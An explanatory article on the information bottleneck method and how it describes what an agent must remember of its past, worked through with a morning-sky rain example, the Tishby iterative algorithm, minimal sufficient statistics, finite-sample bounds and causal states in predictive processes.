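# The information bottleneck in models of agents: what an agent must keep of its past

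## What is an information bottleneck, and what is it applied to in an agent?

The information bottleneck is a method in information theory for summarising one quantity so that the summary stays informative about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives two examples: a picture of a face, which provides information about the person's name, and speech sounds, which provide information about the words spoken. Most of the signal in such cases (lighting, accent, background noise) has little to do with the name or the words, and a good summary would drop it. The method treats finding a good summary as an optimisation problem, with a penalty for each bit the summary keeps about the original and a reward for each bit it carries about the quantity of interest.

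An agent is anything that observes and acts over time, such as an animal, a robot or a program that plays a game. It faces the same problem, because its observations keep accumulating but its memory does not grow with them. Researchers therefore use the bottleneck to describe what an agent has to keep. An agent model here is a formal description of an agent with a limited memory between its past and its choices. The memory need not contain a model of the world. For example, a thermostat that stores one temperature reading fits the description, but few people would call that reading a model of the house.

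### Measuring information: a morning sky

Suppose an agent looks at the sky every morning, and the sky is equally likely to be clear, hazy, grey or black. The probability of rain that day is 0.1 if the sky is clear, 0.3 if hazy, 0.7 if grey and 0.9 if black. The agent also sees whether a neighbour's blind is up or down. The blind is up half the time, independently of the sky and the rain. X is the whole observation, sky and blind together, and Y is whether it rains that day.

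The *entropy* of a quantity measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

with the sum running over all the values x that X can take. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains the formula through compression: a long message of N independent letters, each with entropy H, compresses to about N × H bits. The observation X has eight equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, two for the sky and one for the blind. For an event that happens with probability p, the formula becomes

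h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Over all mornings, the chance of rain is the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, which is 0.5, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after one has seen X. The blind makes no difference to it, since the chance of rain under a given sky is the same whether the blind is up or down. That leaves four cases to average:

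| Sky | Chance of rain | Entropy of rain under this sky (bits) | Divergence from a 50% forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Hazy | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Grey | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Black | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty that the observation brings about:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.675 = 0.325 bits.

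An observation with 3 bits of entropy carries about a third of a bit of information about rain. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, as the blind and the rain are.

The last column of the table holds the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a forecast q does when the true distribution is p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)).

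Witten interprets the divergence as the rate at which evidence exposes a wrong theory. Someone who keeps believing in a 50% chance of rain under clear skies, when the true chance is 10%, is wrong by 0.531 bits a day. In the long run, the probability that this person must assign to the weather actually seen shrinks by about 30% with each further clear morning. The divergence is never negative, and it is not symmetric. Forecasting 0.3 when the truth is 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.168 bits, while the opposite mistake gives 0.222. Averaged over the four skies, the divergence from the 50% forecast is again 0.325 bits, because mutual information is the average divergence between the forecast made after looking and the forecast made without looking.

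One more fact is needed, the *data processing inequality*. If someone computes a summary T from X alone, without a separate look at Y, then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing an observation of the sky can lose information about the rain but can never add any. Suppose the agent notes only whether the sky was light (clear or hazy) or dark (grey or black). Rain follows a light sky with probability 0.2 and a dark one with probability 0.8, so the note carries 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits about rain. Further processing of the note can't recover the other 0.047 bits.

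### The objective and the price β

The light-or-dark note throws away two of the observation's three bits and still holds most of what the observation had to offer about rain. The objective of Tishby and colleagues makes this kind of bargain exact. Out of all the rules for producing a summary T from X, find the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

A rule here is a set of probabilities p(t|x), so the same sky x can lead to different summaries t on different days.

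I(X;T) is the size of the summary, counted as the number of bits it retains about the original. Tishby and colleagues took care to separate this from the entropy of T itself. A summary that includes a coin toss of its own has one more bit of entropy and retains nothing more about the sky. I(T;Y) is the usefulness of the summary, counted in bits about the relevant variable Y. The trade-off parameter β sets the exchange rate between them: it is the number of bits of memory that one bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 information about Y is worth nothing and the best summary is a blank. As β grows, finer and finer distinctions become worth their cost, provided that they bear on Y. (The literature has no settled convention. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, attach β to the compression term, and a large β in their formulas therefore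 favours forgetting.)

The table compares four simple summaries of the morning to show the effect of the trade-off weight. The last three columns give the value of the objective, where lower is better.

| What the agent keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | β = 2 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light or dark | 1 | 0.278 | 0.44 | −1.78 | −7.34 |
| Which of the four skies | 2 | 0.325 | 1.35 | −1.25 | −7.75 |
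| Sky and blind | 3 | 0.325 | 2.35 | −0.25 | −6.75 |

When the weight on predictive information is 2, it is best to keep nothing; at 10, to keep light or dark; and at 30, to keep the exact sky. Keeping the blind doesn't help at any weight, because it adds a bit to the summary but no predictive information. Summaries that involve chance do better than all four of these at some weights. Finding the best rule overall requires solving equations that Tishby and colleagues derived from the objective.

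The trade-off can be drawn as a graph with the bits kept, I(X;T), on the horizontal axis and the bits about the relevant variable, I(T;Y), on the vertical axis. Every possible summary is a point, and the upper edge of the region these points fill is the bottleneck curve. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the problem as a search for the smallest summary that carries at least a required amount of information about Y. For the sky, the curve starts at the origin, passes at or slightly above the point (1, 0.278), reaches 0.325 at 2 bits and then stays flat. It bends downwards, so each further bit of memory adds less information about rain than the one before. Its slope at any point is 1/β. An agent for which β is 10 should keep adding memory until the next small piece adds only a tenth of its size in information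 about rain.

The curve leaves the origin with a slope of at most 1, because a summary computed from X never carries more bits about Y than it carries about X. Tishby and colleagues wrongly described this slope as infinite in the original paper. At any β below 1, then, the best summary is the empty one. The threshold is usually higher than 1. Wu et al., in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, found a sharp transition at a minimum value of β that depends on the data, and below it the empty summary is optimal. If β is set too low, a system trained on this objective will learn nothing, even though it meets the objective perfectly.

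Another problem arises when X completely determines Y. Suppose that two of the skies always brought rain and the other two never did. Each bit kept would then give the agent a full bit about rain until it had the answer, and further bits would add nothing, so the curve would rise diagonally to 1 bit and then stay flat. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that varying β cannot trace out a curve of this shape. Every β above 1 gives the same solution, the corner where the diagonal meets the flat line, and at β = 1 all the points on the diagonal tie. β therefore can't be used to choose a trade-off between compression and prediction. They also show that the problem persists approximately when X nearly determines Y, and they think that most real classification tasks are of this sort.

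### The difference from ordinary lossy compression

Rate–distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon and was in use by engineers long before 1999, also minimises I(X;T), but subject to a limit on distortion, a number that measures how bad it is to have t in place of x. Someone has to choose that measure beforehand, such as the squared difference in brightness at each point, which might be used for a photograph.

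The choice of distortion measure matters a great deal. Suppose the morning's observation is written as three binary digits: light or dark, extreme or moderate, and blind up or blind down. Suppose also that the distortion is the number of digits that a reader of the summary gets wrong. With room for one bit, keeping only the blind's position scores exactly as well as keeping only light or dark, even though one of these summaries carries 0.278 bits about rain and the other carries none. Tishby and colleagues made the strong general claim that an arbitrary distortion function amounts to an arbitrary selection of features. In their example of speech, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a compressor that needs only the words can shrink a recording enormously. But nobody knows how to write down the function of two sound waves that measures how much of the wording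 has been lost.

They avoided this by replacing the distortion measure with a second variable, Y. For speech, Y could be the transcript if the words matter, or the speaker's identity if the question is who is talking. The mathematics then yields a suitable distortion, the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) between the forecast of Y from the full observation and the forecast from the summary. Filing a clear morning under "light" changes the forecast of rain from 0.1 to 0.2, a divergence of 0.053 bits. For a hazy morning, the divergence is 0.041 bits. The dark skies give the same figures, and the average, 0.047 bits, is exactly the information about rain lost by noting only light or dark.

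The information bottleneck is closer to rate–distortion theory than the 1999 paper made it look. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the original use of mutual information as based on intuition and linked only later to a well-posed coding problem. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's account of that link, an encoder sees X and a decoder forecasts Y, with a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what actually happened. The bottleneck is the best achievable compression in this set-up, so it is lossy compression with one particular penalty built in. The user doesn't have to design a distortion measure, but must still decide what matters and know the joint distribution of X and Y, which Tishby and colleagues took as given. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also trace the mathematical problem to a 1975 paper by Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner, who wanted it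 for a different purpose.

### History, memory and belief

In an agent the thing to summarise is the past. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, set out the standard description. At each time t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_{t+1}. Everything up to time t makes up the history,

h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t).

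The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the history. These definitions cover many situations, including a program that advises someone by text message on changing a light bulb, where the answer to a question depends on everything the two have already written.

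A policy that uses the full history is easy to define but impractical to build, because it has to specify what to do after every possible history. Thirty mornings of sky and blind come to 90 bits, or about 10²⁷ possible histories. In *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, royf (2012) concludes that the agent needs a memory M_t that it can update at each step from the previous memory and the newest observation (and the latest action, where its actions matter). The agent discards the older observations and chooses its actions using M_t alone. By the data processing inequality, its later computations cannot recover any information about the world that M_t has lost.

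Some real agents have very crude memories. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of DQN, a neural network that learned to play arcade games from the screen. The simplified version chooses each move based on a fixed number of the most recent images. This memory discards images by age, regardless of relevance, so it loses any object that left the screen before the oldest stored image, and it stores a static background again in every image.

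At the other extreme, the agent's memory loses nothing relevant. Usually the agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has only partial evidence about it from its observations. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over that hidden state, given the history. Suppose the weather comes in wet and dry spells that the agent cannot observe directly, and that a spell carries over to the next day with probability 0.9. An agent that is 70% sure of a wet spell today should expect one tomorrow with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If tomorrow's sky is twice as common in wet spells as in dry ones, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 0.80. For this update, the agent needed the previous day's probability and the new day's sky, but none of the earlier skies. royf calls the belief state everything that the agent can possibly know about the world, and *Point-Based Value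 Iteration*, the next post in the series, adds that the set of possible beliefs, unlike the set of histories, does not grow with time.

For an agent with ample memory, then, the belief state is nearly the answer to what it should remember. But Richard Kennaway, a commenter on royf's post, objected that the update uses the exact rules by which the world changes and produces observations, and that the agent's experience doesn't supply those rules. royf replied that the designer builds them into the update, and that anything the designer doesn't know becomes part of the hidden state, which makes the space of beliefs larger and learning harder. Size is also a problem in itself, because a world with 20 hidden yes-or-no features has about a million states, and a belief over them is a list of about a million probabilities. An agent with too little memory for that list has to leave something out,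 and the definition of a belief state doesn't specify what.

The bottleneck can be applied to an agent by putting the history h_t in place of X and the memory M_t in place of T. This leaves open the choice of relevant variable. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, argue that it should be the future. They reason that an organism builds its internal picture from past sensations but takes time to act on it, so only information about what comes next is useful. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that organisms which get the most fitness out of their resources lie on the bottleneck curve between past and future. The difficulty is that the amount of information an agent has about the future does not measure how much that information benefits it. Lu and colleagues point out that information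 is a means to reward in reinforcement learning, whereas in communication it is the goal itself. For example, an agent that only has to decide whether to take an umbrella may treat a grey sky and a black one alike, even though the difference carries information about the rain.

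## How does the trade-off produce a sufficient statistic?

The best summaries have the same form whatever relevant variable Y an agent's designer chooses. Observations that imply similar forecasts of Y tend to share a summary value, and a larger β makes this grouping stricter. As β grows without limit, only observations that imply identical forecasts still share a value. This summary is the minimal sufficient statistic, a term statisticians used decades before the information bottleneck was introduced.

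### Deriving the best rule

The information about rain that the light-or-dark note loses equals the average divergence between the forecasts made with the full sky and with the note, and the same is true of every summary. For a particular x, t and y, the loss is

log (p(y|x)/p(y)) − log (p(y|t)/p(y)) = log (p(y|x)/p(y|t)).

The rule computes t from x alone, so for someone who already knows x, t adds nothing, and y still follows p(y|x). Averaging over y therefore turns the logarithm into a divergence, and averaging over x and t gives

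I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

No summary can change I(X;Y), so minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is the same as minimising I(X;T) plus β times the average divergence. This looks like a rate–distortion problem, but the forecast p(y|t) inside the divergence depends on the rule one is looking for. Tishby and colleagues dealt with this by setting derivatives to zero. A shorter route is to let three things vary separately: the rule p(t|x), a guess r(t) at how often each summary value occurs, and a guess q(y|t) at the forecast that goes with it. Let

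F = Σ p(x) p(t|x) [ log (p(t|x)/r(t)) + β D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t)) ],

with the sum over all x and t. For a fixed rule, a wrong r adds D(p(t)‖r(t)) to F, and a wrong q adds β times the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). Both penalties vanish when the guesses are right, and F is then exactly the quantity to minimise.

Now fix r and q and look for the best rule. Each x contributes its own term, which (with natural logarithms) equals

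D( p(t|x) ‖ r(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t))) / Z(x) ) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities on the right of the double bar add up to 1. The rule enters only through the first divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. At an optimum, changing any one of the three ingredients cannot lower F, so three equations hold together:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x),

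p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x,

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t), summed over x.

The first equation gives the encoder, the rule that assigns summaries to observations. It assigns an observation most often to summary values that are common and whose forecasts are close to the observation's own. The other two equations require the frequencies and forecasts to match those the encoder produces. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) points out that the third is the Bayes-optimal forecast from the summary. Tishby and colleagues call these equations a formal solution because the forecast p(y|t) on the right of the first equation depends on the encoder on the left.

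### The algorithm and where it gets stuck

The equations suggest an iterative procedure that starts from a guess at the forecasts and frequencies, computes the encoder, uses it to recompute the frequencies and forecasts, and repeats.

In the sky example, with β = 10, the algorithm starts with two equally common summary values, one forecasting rain with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. The first pass assigns a clear sky to the drier value 96% of the time and a hazy sky 84% of the time. The drier value's forecast then falls to 0.248, and two more passes bring it to 0.202 and then 0.201. The wetter value's forecast rises symmetrically to 0.799. The algorithm has separated the skies into light and dark without being given those groups.

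Each step minimises F over one ingredient, so F never rises. Because F is also never negative, its value must converge, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value. Tishby and colleagues explain that F is convex in each of the three ingredients separately but not in all of them jointly, so their convergence proof does not show that the solution is unique. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) extends the objective to other measures of information, and its steps also never make the objective worse but are not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) notes that the points where the iteration stops are exactly the solutions of the equations, some of which are sub-optimal.

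If both summary values start with the same forecast, 0.5, the encoder's output doesn't depend on the sky. The forecasts then stay at 0.5, and the algorithm stays at the blank summary, however large β is.

A less obvious trap can arise with three summary values and a β of 100. Suppose the algorithm begins with clear alone, hazy and grey together, and black alone. The middle value forecasts 0.5, which is 0.119 bits away from the hazy sky's own forecast of 0.3. The clear value's forecast is 0.222 bits away. At this β, that difference makes the encoder assign a hazy sky to the clear value on only about one hazy morning in 2,500, so the grouping does not change. It keeps 1.5 bits about the sky and 0.266 bits about rain. Grouping clear with hazy and leaving grey and black separate also keeps 1.5 bits about the sky, but it keeps 0.301 bits about rain. The algorithm would have to pass through worse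 groupings to reach this better one.

The usual precaution is to start the optimization many times. Kolchinsky and colleagues, who trained a neural network on a version of the objective, made 20 runs for each value of β and kept the best. Tishby and colleagues suggest raising β gradually from a small value, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

### What it takes to lose nothing

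R. A. Fisher introduced sufficient statistics in 1922. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times to learn how bent it is. Once they know the number of heads, knowing the order of the tosses doesn't help them estimate the bend, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. In Fisher's setting, Y is the unknown parameter of a probability distribution and X is a sample from that distribution. *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) explains how the idea applies to any pair of variables.

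In bits, a summary T is sufficient when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The loss formula above shows what this requires. The loss is an average of divergences, none of which is negative, so it is zero only if every one of them is zero:

p(y|x) = p(y|t) whenever x can produce t.

Once x is known, t adds no information about y, so p(y|x) = p(y|x,t). The condition is therefore p(y|x,t) = p(y|t), which means that X and Y are independent given T. Conversely, if X and Y are independent given T, every divergence is zero and so is the loss.

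A sufficient statistic may still keep unnecessary information. X itself is always sufficient, for example, and so is the sky together with the blind. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. We can find it from the condition just derived. If x and x' can both produce the same t, then p(y|x) and p(y|x') both equal p(y|t), so a sufficient statistic never merges two observations with different forecasts.

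Let S be the summary that puts two observations x and x' in the same group exactly when they give the same forecast, p(y|x) = p(y|x'). S is sufficient because all the observations in a group share the group's forecast. Any sufficient statistic determines the forecast, and therefore determines S, so S is minimal.

Because S can be computed from any other sufficient statistic T, the data processing inequality gives I(X;S) ≤ I(X;T). Shamir and colleagues also prove the converse: among summaries that keep all the information about Y, those that keep the fewest bits about X are the minimal sufficient statistics, apart from differences in labelling. When X is the past and Y the future of the same process, the groups of pasts that share a value of S are called causal states.

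In the morning-sky example, the minimal sufficient statistic discards the blind but keeps the four skies distinct, because no two of them have the same chance of rain. It keeps 2 of the 3 bits and all 0.325 bits of information about rain.

Sufficiency is a very strict standard. If the chance of rain were 0.1000 under a clear sky and 0.1001 under a hazy one, the minimal sufficient statistic would still separate them, although merging them would save half a bit of memory and lose almost no information about rain. In a world with many kinds of observation, hardly any two forecasts are exactly equal, so requiring sufficiency may allow almost no compression. Classical statistics has a related difficulty. Shamir and colleagues cite the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, by which a sufficient statistic whose size does not grow with the sample exists only for the exponential family of distributions,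 which includes the normal distribution. The bottleneck avoids this difficulty by letting a summary be sufficient to a degree set by β.

### Why a larger β brings the optimum closer

Let T be the best summary at some β, with no limit on the number of values it may take. It scores at least as well as S does:

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;S) − β I(X;Y).

Rearranged, this becomes

β [ I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) ] ≤ I(X;S) − I(X;T).

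The left side cannot be negative, so the best summary never keeps more bits about X than the minimal sufficient statistic S does. The right side is at most I(X;S), so the information lost about Y is at most I(X;S)/β. As β grows, this loss shrinks to zero, and the summary approaches a sufficient statistic that keeps no more bits about X than S does, which makes it minimal.

Tishby and colleagues wrote that increasing β towards infinity pushes the summary towards arbitrarily fine detail. The inequality shows that this detail has an upper limit, which is two bits for the sky.

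At a finite β, however, the optimal summary is usually not sufficient. The encoder gives t a probability proportional to p(t) exp(−βD), which for any t in use is zero only if D is infinite. D is infinite only when the forecast attached to t rules out something that can happen after x. Rain and no rain are both possible under every sky, so the encoder gives every sky some chance of each summary value in use. Such a summary could be sufficient only if all the skies shared one forecast, and they don't. The encoder therefore mixes skies with different forecasts at every finite β, though at a large β the mixing may be too slight to notice.

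### How much the sky summary keeps

If the rule must put each sky in exactly one group, recording only light or dark takes 1 bit and keeps 0.278 of the 0.325 bits about rain, or 86%. This is better than recording nothing when β exceeds 1/0.278, about 3.6. Recording the exact sky takes a second bit and adds only 0.0468 bits about rain, so it becomes worthwhile when β exceeds 1/0.0468, about 21.4. Splitting only the light skies or only the dark ones, for three groups in all, takes half as much extra memory and adds half as much information about rain, so it becomes worthwhile at the same β. No other hard grouping of the four skies is optimal at any β.

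Soft encoders, which may assign a sky to different values on different days, do better:

| β | Best hard grouping | Its objective | Soft: I(X;T) | Soft: I(T;Y) | Soft: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0.33 | 0.121 | −0.03 |
| 5 | Light or dark | −0.39 | 0.79 | 0.246 | −0.44 |
| 10 | Light or dark | −1.78 | 0.98 | 0.276 | −1.78 |
| 20 | Light or dark | −4.56 | 1.46 | 0.305 | −4.63 |
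| 30 | Exact sky | −7.75 | 1.84 | 0.321 | −7.78 |

At β = 5, the best encoder assigns a clear sky to the drier value 99% of the time and a hazy sky 93% of the time. The hazy sky is the doubtful case, so it makes sense to use less memory to record it reliably. At β = 10, the encoder assigns haze to the drier value 99.6% of the time, and the soft rule's advantage has shrunk to 0.003. The advantage grows again at β = 20, where a hard rule must use either the whole second bit or none of it. The soft rule uses a little under half of it to separate grey from black, but records a black sky as grey 19% of the time and a grey sky as black 6% of the time. By β = 30, these errors have fallen to about 4% and 1%, and the summary keeps 99% of the information about rain.

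The soft rule also starts to keep information earlier, at β = 2.5, which is the variance of the outcome (0.25) divided by the variance of the forecasts across the skies (0.1). Within the dark half, the same ratio is 0.16/0.01 = 16, and the rule starts to distinguish grey from black near that value.

Tishby and colleagues described the points where the solution acquires a new distinction as phase transitions. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) derived a practical condition for these transitions and tested it on image classification. As they raised β, accuracy rose in jumps, which came when the system began to distinguish another class of image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their method predicted when the system would learn each new class.

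### When the observation settles the answer

When two of the skies always bring rain and the other two never do, every β above 1 selects the same summary, at the corner where the diagonal part of the bottleneck curve ends. This summary is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its encoder is deterministic. The choice of β therefore hardly matters to someone who wants only that statistic. But someone with less memory than the corner requires can't use β to choose a smaller summary, such as the one at half a bit, because no value of β picks out a single point below the corner.

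Kolchinsky and colleagues reply with an amended objective that squares the compression term. In the sign convention used here, it is to minimise

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

On the diagonal, a summary with r bits about X has r bits about Y, so for the always-or-never sky the objective is r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. The best summary now keeps half a bit at β = 1 and the full bit at β = 2, and every amount in between has its own β. The amended objective provably recovers the whole curve in other cases too.

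In experiments on MNIST, a neural network passed each image through a layer of two noisy units. Training with the original objective produced only three kinds of solution: one with no compression, one with a compact cluster for each of the ten digits, and one that kept no information about the image. Training with the squared version produced intermediate solutions, including some with six clusters and some with three.

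The amendment lets β control the trade-off again, but the solutions it finds can still be poor summaries. One of the three-cluster solutions put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the remaining eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. All such groupings score about equally well, because the digits are about equally common and the objective does not depend on how similar they are to one another. Every point on the diagonal also has an even less interesting solution, which gives the right answer with probability α and otherwise gives the same reply whatever the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful representations requires some criterion besides the bottleneck.

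The difficulty remains even with a little noise. Suppose the dry skies bring rain one day in a thousand, and the wet skies stay dry one day in a thousand. Their bound then implies that at β = 2 the original objective still selects a summary with at least 0.87 bits about rain, close to the one bit at the corner. The four-sky example avoids this difficulty only because its forecasts are so uncertain.

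Kolchinsky and colleagues also note that Y can look like a function of X merely because no input occurs twice in the data. An agent's records usually have this property because long histories almost never repeat. Each recorded history then has exactly one recorded future, even if the world is highly random. An agent that took its records for the true distribution would conclude that the past fully determines the future.

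### When the probabilities are estimates

The calculations so far took p(x,y) as given. In practice, the designer or the agent has to estimate it, and estimates from few samples make irrelevant details look informative. Suppose the agent computes the information from counts of how often each combination of sky, blind and rain occurred over 100 mornings. By the standard correction for small samples, the blind will appear to add about 0.03 bits of information about rain, although it adds none. At β = 40, the agent would find the blind worth remembering, but at β = 20 it would usually leave the blind out. Compression protects the agent from sampling errors because false patterns tend to be weak, and a lower β filters out weak patterns.

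Shamir and colleagues turned this intuition into theorems. Their first concerns a rule p(t|x) fixed before anyone looks at the data. With m samples, the estimate of I(T;Y) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, off by no more than about

(3|T| + 2) · log m · √(log(4/δ)) / √(2m),

in natural units, where |T| is the number of summary values and a further term shrinks like 1/m. The number of possible observations does not appear. An agent can therefore judge a coarse summary of a very rich observation without having seen most of the values that the observation can take.

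The guarantee is weak. For the light-or-dark note, with a million mornings and 95% confidence, it limits the error to 0.24 bits, almost as much as the 0.278 bits the note carries. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.025 bits after only a thousand mornings. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the error scales than for estimating how much data a particular agent needs.

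Usually the same data are used to choose and evaluate the rule, which makes the error harder to bound. Shamir and colleagues also bound the error in this case, for all rules at once, and the bound tightens as the summary depends less on X. If the summary ignores X altogether, the error is zero. In one version of the theorem, the leading term grows with √(|T| · I(X;T)), so the compression term of the objective both measures memory and limits how far the estimated I(T;Y) can differ from the true value.

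The finite-sample bounds are independent of the number of possible observations when the compression rule is fixed in advance, but *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) restates them without that condition. When the rule is chosen using the data, the simplest of the 2010 bounds grows with the square root of the number of possible observations, and the version with I(X;T) has constants that increase as the rarest observation gets rarer. These constants would be enormous for an agent whose observations are whole histories, most of them extremely rare. Compression still helps such an agent, but the theorems do not guarantee that it helps enough.

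They also concern the accuracy of an information estimate, not the accuracy of decisions. Shamir and colleagues connect the two only in a preliminary way, for sorting documents by topic from their words. If the topics are about equally distinct from one another and a summary of the words keeps a fraction α of the relevant information, the documents must be 1/α times as long to give a similar bound on the error rate. With a summary that kept 86%, as light-or-dark does for rain, they would need about 17% more words. Guarantees for representations that a neural network learns came later still, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) claims the first rigorous one.

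## How much of the past must an agent keep to predict the future?

An agent that only watches makes no choices, so the simplest relevant variable for it is everything it will observe later. A memory M has *predictive sufficiency* if it predicts the future as well as the full history does, that is, if I(M;future) = I(past;future). A memory never carries more bits about the future than it keeps about the past, so a predictively sufficient memory must keep at least I(past;future) bits, and in many worlds a good deal more.

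### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, call I(past;future) the *predictive information* and ask how it grows with the length of the record. They assume that the statistics of the process don't drift over time, so the entropy S(N) of N consecutive observations depends only on N. For N past and N′ future observations,

I(past;future) = S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′).

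Now split the entropy into a part proportional to the length of the record and a remainder:

S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N).

S₀ is the uncertainty that each new observation adds in the long run, and S₁(N) grows more slowly than N. The terms proportional to length cancel, because S₀N + S₀N′ − S₀(N + N′) = 0. If the future extends without end, the predictive information is S₁(N). The agent's record grows in proportion to N, but its predictive information grows more slowly, so the share of the record that bears on the future shrinks towards zero.

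Suppose a bent coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A record of 1,000 tosses has an entropy of about 726 bits. The number of heads is the minimal sufficient statistic, with an entropy of about 10 bits. But the record carries only about 4.4 bits of information about all future tosses combined. The number of heads depends on luck as well as on the bend, and the agent can't separate the two, so it stores both. Rounding the number to the nearest ten saves about 3.3 bits of memory and loses less than a tenth of a bit of information about the future.

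Bialek and colleagues found three ways that predictive information can change as the record gets longer, and illustrated them with simulated chains of a billion spins (tiny magnets that point up or down). In one chain, neighbouring spins interact with a fixed strength. Only the last spin helps to predict the next one, so the predictive information stays constant. In another chain, the strength changes every 400,000 spins. An observer can keep improving its estimate of the current strength, and the predictive information grows like the logarithm of the record's length, N. When the interactions also reach across long distances, an observer can detect ever weaker interactions in longer records, and the predictive information grows like a power of N.

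The logarithmic case covers most textbook learning problems. If the rule behind the data has K unknown parameters, the predictive information grows as

(K/2) log₂ N.

Doubling the record therefore adds half a bit per parameter. The power-law case arises when no fixed number of parameters describes the rule, for example when the agent must learn an arbitrary smooth curve. Bialek and colleagues mention hints that language is also a power-law case. In both cases, an agent that keeps all predictive information needs a memory that grows without limit, although far more slowly than its record.

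### Causal states

Predictive information measures how many bits the past carries about the future, but it does not identify which distinctions between pasts the agent should keep. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) identifies them using *causal states*, the groups of pasts that imply the same distribution over all futures. The concept comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies prediction. The causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the future from the past. Their name is slightly misleading, because they are defined by prediction, without any experiment on causes. The entropy of the causal state is the *statistical complexity* of the process, which measures how much an ideal predictor must store.

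Still and colleagues prove that the bottleneck finds these groups by itself as β grows without limit. Their proof applies the earlier result about minimal sufficient statistics to the past and the future. The compression term matters even in this limit, because without it every memory that is sufficient for prediction would tie, including one that stores the entire record. The term makes a deterministic memory that predicts as well as the causal states score worse than they do by exactly the number of extra bits it stores.

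### Two processes with the same memory and different forecasts

Two simple sources of 0s and 1s show how far the bits stored can differ from the bits about the future.

| | Golden mean process | Even process |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A 1 always follows a 0; after a 1, the odds are even | 1s come in blocks of even length; after a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the odds are even |
| Share of 0s | 1/3 | 1/3 |
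| New uncertainty per symbol (bits) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| What the causal state records | Whether the last symbol was 0 or 1 | Whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd |
| Bits in the causal state | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Bits about the future | 0.252 | 0.918 |

In the golden mean process, a 1 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a 0 is always followed by a 1. The 0s are therefore half as common as the 1s, and the last symbol has an entropy of h(1/3) = 0.918 bits. An agent that doesn't know the last symbol also has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next one. An agent that knows the last symbol has one bit of uncertainty after a 1, which is two-thirds of the time, and none after a 0, for an average of 0.667 bits. The difference, 0.252 bits, is the predictive information.

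The other 0.667 bits are the part of the agent's memory that someone could not work out even after seeing the whole future. If the future begins with a 0, the last symbol must have been a 1. If it begins with a 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the last symbol is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, and nothing that comes later helps to tell which. One bit of the memory is then impossible to recover, which averages to 0.667 bits overall. The agent still has to remember the last symbol, because a 0 is always followed by a 1, while a 1 is equally likely to be followed by either symbol. An agent may therefore have to store more bits than it can use in prediction.

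The even process has no such overhead. Any long enough future contains a 0, and the number of 1s before the first 0 is even when the agent's state is even and odd when it is odd. The future therefore determines the state completely, so all the information the agent stores is about the future.

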